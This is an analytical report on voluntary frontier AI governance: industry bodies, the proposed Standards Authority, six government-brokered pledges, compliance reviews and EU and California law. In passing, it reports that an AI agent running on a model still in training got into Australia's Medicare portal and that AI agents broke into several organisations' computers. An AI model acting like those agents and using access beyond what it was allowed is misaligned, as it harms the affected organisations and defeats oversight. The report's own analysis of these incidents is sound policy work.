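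The most detailed outside report came in April 2026, when Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on the outputs of their models without permission. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, the story as carried by Hindustan Times, OpenAI confirmed its part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Distillation is a safety concern because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. But US officials estimated that it also cost American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. That gives the firms an unusually strong reason to cooperate, whereas they have much less to gain from telling each other about their own mistakes.

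Even here they held back some information because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat*. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance.

The agreement is voluntary, so a member can choose not to share a discovery. The Forum's public description of the agreement includes no power to inspect a model, delay a release or penalise a member. The agreement covers only the six firms, although the Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers. Organisations harmed by a member's model are usually outside the group. Even if OpenAI had told the other five companies about the Medicare access in June, Services Australia would not have known about it.

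The Frontier Model Forum (2026) described voluntary briefings to governments as informal exchanges "shaped by mutual agreement about what is useful to share". It distinguished them from incident reporting, in which a company must notify an authority within a set time. Meserole told Congress that he would not advocate specific policies, but he advised it to strengthen existing channels before building new ones. Existing channels are faster to use, but they leave companies to decide what to say, and the Medicare case shows the risk of that.

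### From Hassabis's essay to a private plan

When Meserole gave that advice, the Forum had existed for almost three years without the power to test anyone's model. The following month, Demis Hassabis made a more ambitious proposal in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which belongs to one of the Forum's founders. He suggested that the United States set up a standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision.

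The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored highly enough would count as a frontier model, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open. Less capable models, for example from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Most of the money would come from industry, but independent experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on the board. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough.

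Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". That wording makes 30 days the maximum, so a developer could submit its model three days before launch and still comply. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes the period as at least 30 days, which would be a much stronger rule and give evaluators some protection against the kind of deadline Britain's institute faced with Astra. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

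The proposal quickly attracted support. Kahn reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, who generally opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. Hassabis wanted the body to be working before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Treasury Secretary had helped develop a version to be overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA.

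That public-private version stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed a report that a draft executive order lacked enough support inside the administration. The White House had reportedly told the three companies to reach agreement within the industry before the government became involved.

On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that had grown out of Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Unnamed sources told the news site The Information that the talks had started before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination on 12 September (*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*). On 24 September, the site's *Google, OpenAI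 and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited sources it did not name who described a body without government oversight, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that would launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* gives more details from that second report, including the names of people the working group had considered for senior positions. Condoleezza Rice, a former US Secretary of State, was on a shortlist for chair. Paul Christiano, who advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, was a possible scientific adviser. He would bring rare expertise, but he has ties to the government's testing centre and to a company that the authority would set standards for.

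It is unclear whether the three companies want a purely private body in the long run. By early November, Google was publicly proposing a Federal AI Regulation Organization, which industry would fund and government would supervise. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared that proposal with the other companies' positions. Anthropic wanted a new government agency that could block dangerous releases. OpenAI wanted CAISI to become the government's main testing body, but did not address whether CAISI should be able to stop a release. The private authority may be a first step towards any of these, or it may be what the companies could set up without Congress.

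### Four jobs, with decisions still open

The reports give the Standards Authority four functions. Each depends on a decision that the working group had not announced by late September.

The authority would support outside organisations that test models before release. Its planners disagreed about whether it should also run tests itself, alongside CAISI. Those in favour argued that CAISI lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly. CAISI also lacked stable leadership. Kahn reported in July that its director had resigned after about three months. An authority with its own computers and staff could test more models and compare them consistently. But the companies being tested would be paying the testers. If outside organisations did all the testing, somebody would still have to choose and pay them.

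Hassabis wanted the tests to change perhaps every quarter, because developers can train a model to do well on a test they know. The body would at first design the tests in consultation with the companies and would write secret ones only later. Companies would therefore find it easiest to influence the early results, which would have to persuade everybody that the system works.

The second function is to write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents. The working group would have to decide who receives reports and how soon. If reports go only to the authority, its members will learn from each other's mistakes, but the owner of a hacked server will not know about the hack. The companies' existing positions are also hard to combine. Anthropic has proposed a 15-day limit for reporting stolen weights, according to Pielemeier and colleagues, while OpenAI told Singapore only that it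 warns the affected organisation once it is confident an incident has happened.

Turning voluntary commitments into measurable practice could be the most useful of the four. A promise to test a model before release means little until someone has specified which version to test, how long the testers get and what they may publish. Shared definitions could also make one company's "High" risk rating comparable with another's. But the companies that made the promises would help choose the definitions, and would prefer ones they already meet. It is also undecided whether the authority would publicly name members that fall short.

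The authority would also set qualifications for the auditors who examine models and companies. It would have to decide what they examine and who assigns them. Google has suggested using established audit firms, which would initially check whether a company had followed its own stated process. A company with a weak process could pass such an audit every year. Even a well-qualified auditor may try to please a company in the hope of more work. Anthropic has proposed assigning assessors at random to reduce this incentive.

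### What FINRA has that a private authority would lack

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its own members, but much of its power comes from federal law. Almost every American firm that trades securities for the public has to belong to it.

| Power | FINRA | A purely private AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers who serve the public | A developer can refuse to join, or leave |
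| Fines | FINRA can fine members and suspend those that don't pay | Members could agree to fines by contract, then leave to avoid future ones |
| Expulsion | An expelled firm generally cannot stay in the business | An expelled developer can keep releasing models |
| Federal supervision | The SEC reviews FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties | No public agency can reject a weak rule or overturn an unfair penalty |

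The reported plan doesn't specify any enforcement powers. It also omits the most important part of Hassabis's proposal, a later stage when models would have to pass before anyone could deploy them in the United States. Only a government can impose that requirement on companies that haven't agreed to it.

A private authority could gain some power indirectly if banks, insurers and government departments bought AI services only from its members, because an expelled company would lose those customers. But customers would care about membership only if the authority already had a reputation for strictness, and it could hardly earn one without risking a quarrel with the companies that fund it. FINRA has thousands of members, so losing one would matter little, but if Google left the Standards Authority, the authority would lose one of its three founders and probably a large part of its funding.

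FINRA's record suggests that legal powers aren't enough. Kahn quoted Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, as saying that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply properly. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" as a warning to investors. In the first year it labelled none, although the consultancy SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. SLCG advises firms involved in securities lawsuits, so it may be inclined to see misconduct, but the gap is large. A private AI authority would face the same temptation to go easy on its funders, and no regulator like the SEC would oversee it.

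Federal supervision would also leave some models out. Kahn pointed out that a rule for the US market would cover models from foreign companies that want American customers, but not a model that another government builds for its army.

### Who would write the rules, and for whom

Cohere, a Canadian developer, has made the most direct objection. In September its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that nobody disputes the need for guardrails. He says the disagreement is about who should write the rules, who can take part and whose interests the rules serve.

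Cohere has a commercial interest in saying this, and in 2022 it wrote joint release guidance itself, with OpenAI and AI21 Labs. But that guidance was voluntary. A standard that customers or governments require could hurt a smaller firm even if every rule in it were sensible, because auditing similar models costs roughly the same whether the developer is Google or a company with a hundredth of its revenue.

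Hassabis answers that models below the frontier would be exempt. The exemption would help Cohere only while its models stayed below the threshold, and the body would keep moving the threshold. Buyers might also start to demand certificates from exempt developers. Giving companies outside the founding group a vote on the benchmarks would protect them better.

Meta belongs to the Forum but objects to review before release. Pielemeier and colleagues report that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thinks delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. He proposes instead that, during training, companies give the government access to their models and lend it technical staff. This has some merit, since the agent that got into the Medicare portal ran on a model still in training. But testing a half-trained model can't establish what the finished one will do, so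 early access would work better alongside a final test than in place of one.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has attacked the warnings behind these proposals, calling predictions that AI could destroy humanity "irresponsible" and unscientific. He was speaking generally, not about the Standards Authority, but anyone who agrees with him will see less need for such a body. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use for training, so it would probably lose sales if they slowed down.

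Developers of open-weight models have a more technical reason to worry. Hassabis would require companies to help fix critical vulnerabilities after release, but the developer of an open-weight model can't make people install a fix. A rule that required effective fixes might therefore prevent open-weight release even without explicitly banning it.

Such a rule would also remove cheap competition. Most models from Chinese laboratories have open weights, and Hindustan Times notes that they threaten the business of American companies that charge for access. The rule could still be right on safety grounds, because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released. Outsiders can't tell from the rule's text whether its writers feared misuse or competition, so they have good reason to care who took part in writing it. Hassabis's proposal includes open-source representatives on the board,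 and Google joined a July 2026 statement in favour of open-weight models, but neither the statement nor a minority of board seats would stop the larger developers from writing the rule.

Critics outside the industry worry more about the public. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who heads the non-profit LawZero, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory ones and independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. Pielemeier and colleagues, whose project studies public participation in AI governance, called for inclusive rules based on human rights, with clear liability for harm. The six people reportedly considered for senior roles at the authority are former government officials, investors and technical specialists, and none comes from a consumer or human rights group.

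Supporters can reply that, for now, the realistic alternative is often no test at all. Kahn thought a largely private body might be the most that the Trump administration would accept, and noted that taxpayers wouldn't have to pay for it. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all wanted outside bodies to examine frontier models before release and to be able to limit access to dangerous ones. These are good reasons to start with a private body, provided it publishes its test results and has a date for handing enforcement to a public authority. Without such a date, a government could point to the private body as a reason not to act.

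### The Appia Foundation

OpenAI has also helped found the Appia Foundation, which has a narrower task. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, Appia will turn international standards and other established frameworks into practical criteria that assessors can check. Its host is the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that houses software and standards projects on which rival companies work together.

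Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic product that runs on one company's model and another company's servers. Each supplier may have evidence that its own part is safe, but they may have used different tests and formats. If they shared criteria, an assessor could reuse that evidence and concentrate on the finished product. Appia therefore covers the whole value chain, whereas the Standards Authority would deal mainly with the companies that train frontier models.

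Appia and the Standards Authority would overlap on audits, with Appia planning to specify what an assessor should check and the Standards Authority specifying who is qualified to check it. The two could complement each other, or developers could end up with two sets of requirements and favour the easier one. OpenAI alone names eight other standards groups and industry bodies it takes part in, including the Frontier Model Forum.

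Appia's specifications are meant to be open, so a small developer or a critic should be able to read them and point out a weak test. That answers part of Cohere's complaint, though reading a rule doesn't give a developer a vote on it. Appia's stated task does not include deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Its criteria could still affect releases if a customer's contract or a law required developers to meet them.

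## Pledges brokered by governments, and whether developers kept them

Governments have also got developers to agree on shared rules, usually faster than the developers' own bodies have. A head of state or a minister invites the companies to a meeting, which produces a page or two of promises. Developers made or endorsed six sets of promises this way between July 2023 and December 2026. Only the Seoul pledge of May 2024 includes a promise not to release a model that the company cannot make safe enough, and each company decides for itself what counts as safe enough.

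### From a meeting to a company's policy

A government that wants to influence AI releases can pass a law, which can take years, or ask companies for a voluntary pledge now. It has some bargaining power because companies want to avoid stricter rules and to sell to public agencies. But any company can refuse, so officials need wording that every participating company will accept, which keeps the text short and general.

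Each company then interprets the pledge for its own models and writes that interpretation into its policies. It makes most of the practical decisions at this stage, usually without the government. Researchers, journalists and members of parliament can later compare the company's behaviour with the pledge, but they see only what the company publishes or what leaks.

A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was about how to interpret two of these pledges. Google opened the model to the public in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. It had promised the White House that it would report on its significant public releases, and at Seoul it had promised to be open about how it manages risk. TechCrunch reported that Google considered the first version experimental and planned to publish a card when the model became generally available. According to TIME, 60 British parliamentarians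 accused Google in August 2025 of breaking its Seoul pledge, while Google said it was keeping its commitments. Neither pledge defines a public release or sets a deadline for the report, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

### Six pledges compared

| Pledge | Signatories | Notable absentees | Duties before release | Duties after release | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
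| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 companies, later 16 | Mistral, xAI, Chinese developers | Test for dangers, secure the weights | Reward people who report flaws, help people recognise AI-made images and sound | Companies' own reports |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Alibaba, DeepSeek | Set risk thresholds; hold back a model that exceeds them despite safeguards | Assess risks over the model's whole life | Published safety frameworks |
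| New Delhi commitments, February 2026 | Frontier developers and other AI companies | Governments, which adopted a separate declaration | None tied to a release | Publish usage statistics, test more languages | The published statistics |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Amazon, Microsoft | Control models during training | Keep controls working, fix problems | External auditor, board committee |
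| Paris call, November 2026 | 6 governments, 10 companies, 4 civil society groups | Google, Meta, the US and Chinese governments | Disclose known risks, allow independent evaluation | Be able to stop a model, warn of incidents | Planned public repository of results |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Disputed; several companies helped draft them | Meta and xAI, whom press reports do not name | Design for safety and honesty | Share responsibility for foreseeable harm | None |

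### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first of these pledges, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments. Before a major public release, the company promises to have staff and outside experts attack the model to find out, for example, whether it can help with a biological weapon or copy itself. The company also promises to keep the weights of unreleased models secure and limit access to employees who need it. It promises to publish a report on each significant new model, covering the tests and the model's limitations, but can leave out results that would be irresponsible to disclose.

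The companies also promised to set up or join a forum for sharing information about risks. Four of them publicly founded the Frontier Model Forum the same month, keeping at least this promise.

The preamble describes a duty to make products safe before releasing them to the public. The eight commitments turn that duty into testing and reporting, but none specifies a result that should stop a launch. A company could find a serious danger, report it and release the model anyway without clearly breaking any of the commitments.

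The scope is also unclear. Commitments that mention particular models cover only those more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", for which the text gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples. The wording allows two readings, and each company could choose the one that suited it. If the frontier stays where it was in July 2023, these commitments cover almost every large model since then. If it moves, they cover only a model more powerful than everything already on the market, and the company with the second-best model has no obligations under them.

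The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Congress had not passed such a law by late 2026, so on the companies' own terms the commitments should still apply, even though the administration that obtained them left office in January 2025.

### What the Seoul threshold promises

Britain and South Korea collected the next pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in May 2024. Its signatories came from more countries than those of the White House pledge and included Zhipu AI from China, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Mistral from France.

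Each company promised to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate precautions. It would also check how close its models came to those thresholds, plan how to stay below them, and publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. If no precautions could keep the risk below the threshold, the company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

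Under the Seoul commitments, a company may release a model only if the risk that remains after safeguards is below the maximum acceptable level, but the company both estimates the risk and sets that level. It can therefore comply by reducing the risk, estimating it optimistically or setting a high limit. When a government regulates aircraft or medicines, by contrast, it sets the limit and prescribes, or at least reviews, how manufacturers estimate the risk.

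Suppose two companies have equally capable models that can help a trained biologist, but not a beginner, produce a known pathogen. Company A considers help to trained biologists intolerable and can't find a safeguard that reliably prevents it, so it keeps its model private. Company B considers only help to beginners intolerable, so it releases its model. Both have kept their promise, but Company B's release exposes the public to the risk that Company A refused to create.

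The commitments limit this freedom somewhat, saying that companies should explain how they chose their thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations and take advice from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate". But companies don't need government approval for their frameworks and can rewrite them later, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

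Companies have mostly measured capability instead of risk, because nobody can calculate the probability that a chatbot will contribute to a catastrophe. Their frameworks use if-then commitments, like the ones OpenAI applied to GPT-6 Astra. The Seoul promise bans a release only when safeguards fall short, and OpenAI itself judged Astra's safeguards sufficient, so the release is consistent with the promise.

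A self-chosen threshold is still better than none, because employees can cite it to oppose a hasty launch and outsiders can notice when the company changes it. In 2024 governments also had no reliable tests on which to base a common threshold, which is a reason to let companies experiment for a while. But the commitments set no date for comparing the results and agreeing on one standard.

### New Delhi

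The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which India collected in February 2026, hardly concern releases. Mint (2026) reported that, before the next summit, the signatories would publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI. They would also test how well their systems work in a range of languages, though each company could choose which tests to run and which systems to test.

Both promises could produce useful information. Partnership on AI wants usage statistics from providers, among other data, and tests in neglected languages might reveal safeguards that work only in English. But neither promise limits what a company can release or when.

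Governments at the New Delhi summit adopted their own declaration, which emphasised voluntary, industry-led measures. MeriTalk contrasted it with the declaration from the first summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, which focused much more on safety.

### The White House accord and its second name

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after AI agents broke into the computers of several organisations that summer. The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in general.

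Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a one-page accord with four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangers in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical weapons, and prevents the models from getting into other people's systems. An internal team checks that these controls work. An independent external auditor also assesses them, and an independent board committee receives everyone's reports.

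The accord goes further than the 2023 commitments. Its controls start during training, so they would have covered the prototype that got into Australia's Medicare portal. It also provides for audits of the company itself, whereas the 2023 commitments brought in outsiders only to test models.

The accord is weaker on releases than the Seoul commitments. None of its four layers includes a risk threshold, a test that a model must pass or a promise to delay a launch. The external auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to extracts in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A modest set of controls could pass because the company decides what they are intended to do.

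Some commentators call the September document the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono (2026) uses that name in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, as does LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, written for an association of privacy professionals. It is almost certainly the same document. Both names refer to a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading developers with the same four commitments. LaCasse also dates the Joint Commitment to September, and his deadlines match those the White House announced for the accord.

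The administration's AI task force and the companies set the deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and its board committee should have met to review compliance.

The deadlines seem less binding than LaCasse claims. In the White House statement quoted in The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet on time. LaCasse also says the consequences of missing a date are unknown. Once the dates have passed, outsiders should be able to tell whether a company has hired an auditor. Judging the audit will be harder, because the auditor reports to the board committee and none of the four layers includes a promise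 to publish the findings.

Amazon and Microsoft had both made the 2023 pledge but did not sign the accord, although each sells other developers' models through its cloud service. Crowell & Moring noted that far more companies deploy models than train them, and that it was unclear whether the companies deploying them would adopt the accord.

### The Paris call

France brought together about 50 participants on 9 November 2026, and some of them signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. The Canadian prime minister's office listed the first signatories, and Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) names them all. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The ten companies included Anthropic, Cohere, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and the four civil society groups included Yoshua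 Bengio's LawZero.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the most detail on what the signatories promised. Developers of advanced models will disclose known capabilities, limitations and risks, and let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems. They will also strengthen their internal oversight and set up ways to interrupt a model's operation. The evaluations will focus on misuse for cyberattacks and for nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and on loss of control over a system.

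The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a shared public repository, using standard formats. This could be the most useful part of the call, because readers could compare companies' tests without searching dozens of long system cards. Its usefulness will depend largely on who decides which results are sensitive.

Governments also made promises, which is unusual for these pledges. They plan secure channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks, and they committed to clarifying who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. Clear liability rules would affect companies more than anything else in the call, but each government would still have to change its own law.

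Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* notes that the call includes no sanctions or compulsory deadlines and gives no international authority the power to suspend a model. The call also doesn't specify how anyone would stop a system that runs on many servers. That gap matters particularly for signatories such as Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, which have published model weights and can't recall them.

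Britain and Japan took part in the meeting, and the United States sent its Treasury secretary, but none of the three was on the initial list of signatories. BetaKit reported that China's government, Google and Meta had not signed either. The call remains open to new signatories.

### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December, King Charles III hosted developers at Buckingham Palace for the launch of ten principles. The principles came out of a September meeting at Dumfries House, his estate in Scotland. According to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that works on relations between Britain and the United States, helped facilitate the discussions. Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others helped develop the text.

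Principles that could apply to a release include that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and that prudence at the frontier is common sense. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes another, that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". These principles are sensible but so general that critics would struggle to show that any particular launch had violated one.

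Accounts differ on whether the companies signed. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to the principles but none formally signed them, and that royal sources treated the companies' drafting work and attendance as evidence of support. Freedom Bunker is the weaker source, but its account explains how both versions could have arisen. Whether the companies signed makes little practical difference, because the principles include no enforcement or duty to report, and the Ditchley Foundation says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system.

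### What outside checks have found

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and applied it to the public disclosures of all 16 signatories. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was slightly above 50%.

Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of the required practice, so a company that protects its weights well but never discusses it would get the same score as one that doesn't protect them. Some secrecy is defensible here, because details of the defences could help a thief. But a company could disclose that an outside firm had tested its security without revealing those details.

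The low average is stronger evidence that the pledge was a poor fit for some signatories than that the leading developers broke it. Signatories such as Adobe and Palantir are not mainly known for training frontier models, and several commitments apply only to models beyond the frontier, so these companies may have had little to disclose.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers more than the pledges. It scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used and the effects of their models after release.

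The average fell partly because the 2025 index added new indicators and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the fall doesn't show that every company became more secretive. The gap between IBM and the lowest scorers is more informative, because it suggests that a large company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, so it may gain more from openness than a company with a popular chatbot would.

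The Seoul commitments produced safety frameworks that reviewers can examine directly. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would score only 52%.

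The gaps they found are in the parts of the framework that the Seoul promise depends on. Almost no company stated in numbers how much risk it would tolerate, or specified the capability at which it would pause development. Without these, outsiders can rarely prove that a company crossed its own threshold. The criteria are demanding, and an industry with decades of accident data, such as aviation, can set numerical limits far more easily than AI developers can. But the missing pause conditions are harder to excuse, because a company can decide in advance what would make it stop even if it can't calculate the risk precisely.

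Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter risk management and later signed the Paris call. Some of the same researchers worked on both the White House study and the transparency index. These ties don't make the scores wrong, but they mean that the three assessments aren't fully independent and that the reviewers can't be assumed to be neutral about how much companies should do.

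All three reviews score what companies publish, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. OpenAI scored highest in the White House study the year before the Hugging Face break-in and the late warning to Australia. Those events don't contradict the study, which measured disclosure in 2025, not the quality of OpenAI's monitoring. Partnership on AI's planned Global AI Progress Hub will have a similar limitation.

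Measuring a company's conduct would require people who have access to its systems and records and are independent enough to report bad news. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compared four open letters from July to October 2026, including one from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies and another from a network of organisations that evaluate AI systems. All four treated independent oversight as essential, and three called for shared standards. The evaluators wanted the conditions for credible evaluation to be increasingly standardised, codified and enforced, so that a company couldn't admit evaluators and then withhold what they needed.

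### Deception law and public promises

Breaking a voluntary promise can have legal consequences. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, including statements likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. Londono notes that the FTC could therefore punish developers that break their public promises in the September accord.

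Suppose a bank buys access to a model partly because the developer advertises that an external auditor has checked its controls. If the developer never hired an auditor, the FTC would have a fairly simple case, because it could prove that the statement was false and that customers cared about it. The case would be much harder if the developer had promised only "robust" controls and the bank thought they were weak, because the FTC would first have to establish what customers took "robust" to mean.

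Another limit of the law is that the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it obtains an order against the company and can seek fines if the company violates that order. These fines can be large, but they can come years after the order. In 2019, Facebook paid $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 privacy order.

Deception law may also weaken pledges, because it punishes a company for misleading people about its precautions but not for having few of them. A precise promise is the easiest to enforce, so a company's lawyers will prefer "will aim to" over "will", or advise the company to withdraw a promise before breaking it.

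FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also helps lead the task force that set the accord's deadlines, according to Crowell & Moring, so he should know exactly what the companies promised. But bringing a case against one of them would mean admitting that the president's accord had not worked, which could make the FTC slower to act.

### The European code and California's law

The European Union's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary but was tied to a law from the start. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on everyone who offers general-purpose AI models in the EU, with extra duties for the most powerful models, and the code describes how a company can meet them. A company that signs the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, while one that doesn't has to convince the European Commission in some other way.

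This arrangement largely solves the problem of developers declining to sign. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the AI Act applies to both anyway. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The safety chapter covers models that the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A signatory writes a safety framework, assesses the model, and releases it only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. It normally gives the Commission's AI Office a report on the model before launch. After a serious incident, it has two to fifteen days to send a first report, depending on the kind of harm.

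The signatory still proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk, as under the Seoul commitments. It chooses *Tᵢ* and estimates *Rᵢ* in the earlier rule, but it has to justify both to an authority that can ask for more information, disagree and impose a fine. This would add little more than paperwork to the Seoul commitments if the AI Office approved every framework, so its effect will depend on whether the office has enough experts to challenge a leading developer's estimates.

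California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it.

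The act therefore makes a company's own threshold enforceable but does not impose one set by the state. A developer can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A million-dollar fine is also very small compared with the revenue from a successful model. Having to explain changes publicly may influence developers more than the fine, since a developer that relaxes a threshold shortly before a launch will have to say why.

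Other states have gone further on auditing. Crowell & Moring reports that Illinois requires safety audits and that California passed laws in October 2026 to create a process for validating AI auditors. The September accord describes the job of external auditors in one sentence. The companies that signed it will need such auditors anyway, so the state rules could determine who is qualified.

### Whether pledges bring laws closer

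Supporters of pledges can point to this history. The Seoul commitments led companies to write safety frameworks, or at least to write them faster, and legislators in Brussels and Sacramento then had a working model to copy. A company that already has a framework, an incident team and an outside evaluator also has less reason to fight a law that requires them. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which, according to Crowell & Moring, includes many of the accord's principles. The 2023 White House text described itself as only a first step towards binding obligations.

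Critics can point to what happened at the federal level three years after that first step, when a different president brokered another voluntary accord. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, Trump rejected pleas for more regulation, arguing that it would hinder the United States in competition with China, and made the accord with the companies instead. The accord only suggests that "it may make sense" to turn its steps into law as the technology develops. A legislator who proposes a stricter bill now has to explain why the companies shouldn't first get a chance to keep their pledges.

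Olson, in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, made a related complaint about the Paris summit of February 2025. She argued that governments should have used it to turn the promises from Bletchley Park and Seoul into legal requirements to test new systems before release and share the results. Instead, they issued a vague statement about the benefits of AI, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. A series of summits can give the impression of progress while each host starts a new text on a new theme, and this is partly true of the six pledges. The New Delhi summit did not build on the Seoul thresholds, and the September accord contains no thresholds.

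No one can know whether Congress would have passed a law without the pledges, since it has struggled to regulate technology for many other reasons. But the cases suggest that pledges help when lawmakers already want a law. The EU had agreed on the AI Act before the Seoul summit, and California's legislature was debating bills on frontier models the same year, so both could use the companies' frameworks. Where the people in power don't want a law, as in the Trump administration, they can offer a pledge instead. A pledge with an expiry date would be harder to use as a substitute for a law.

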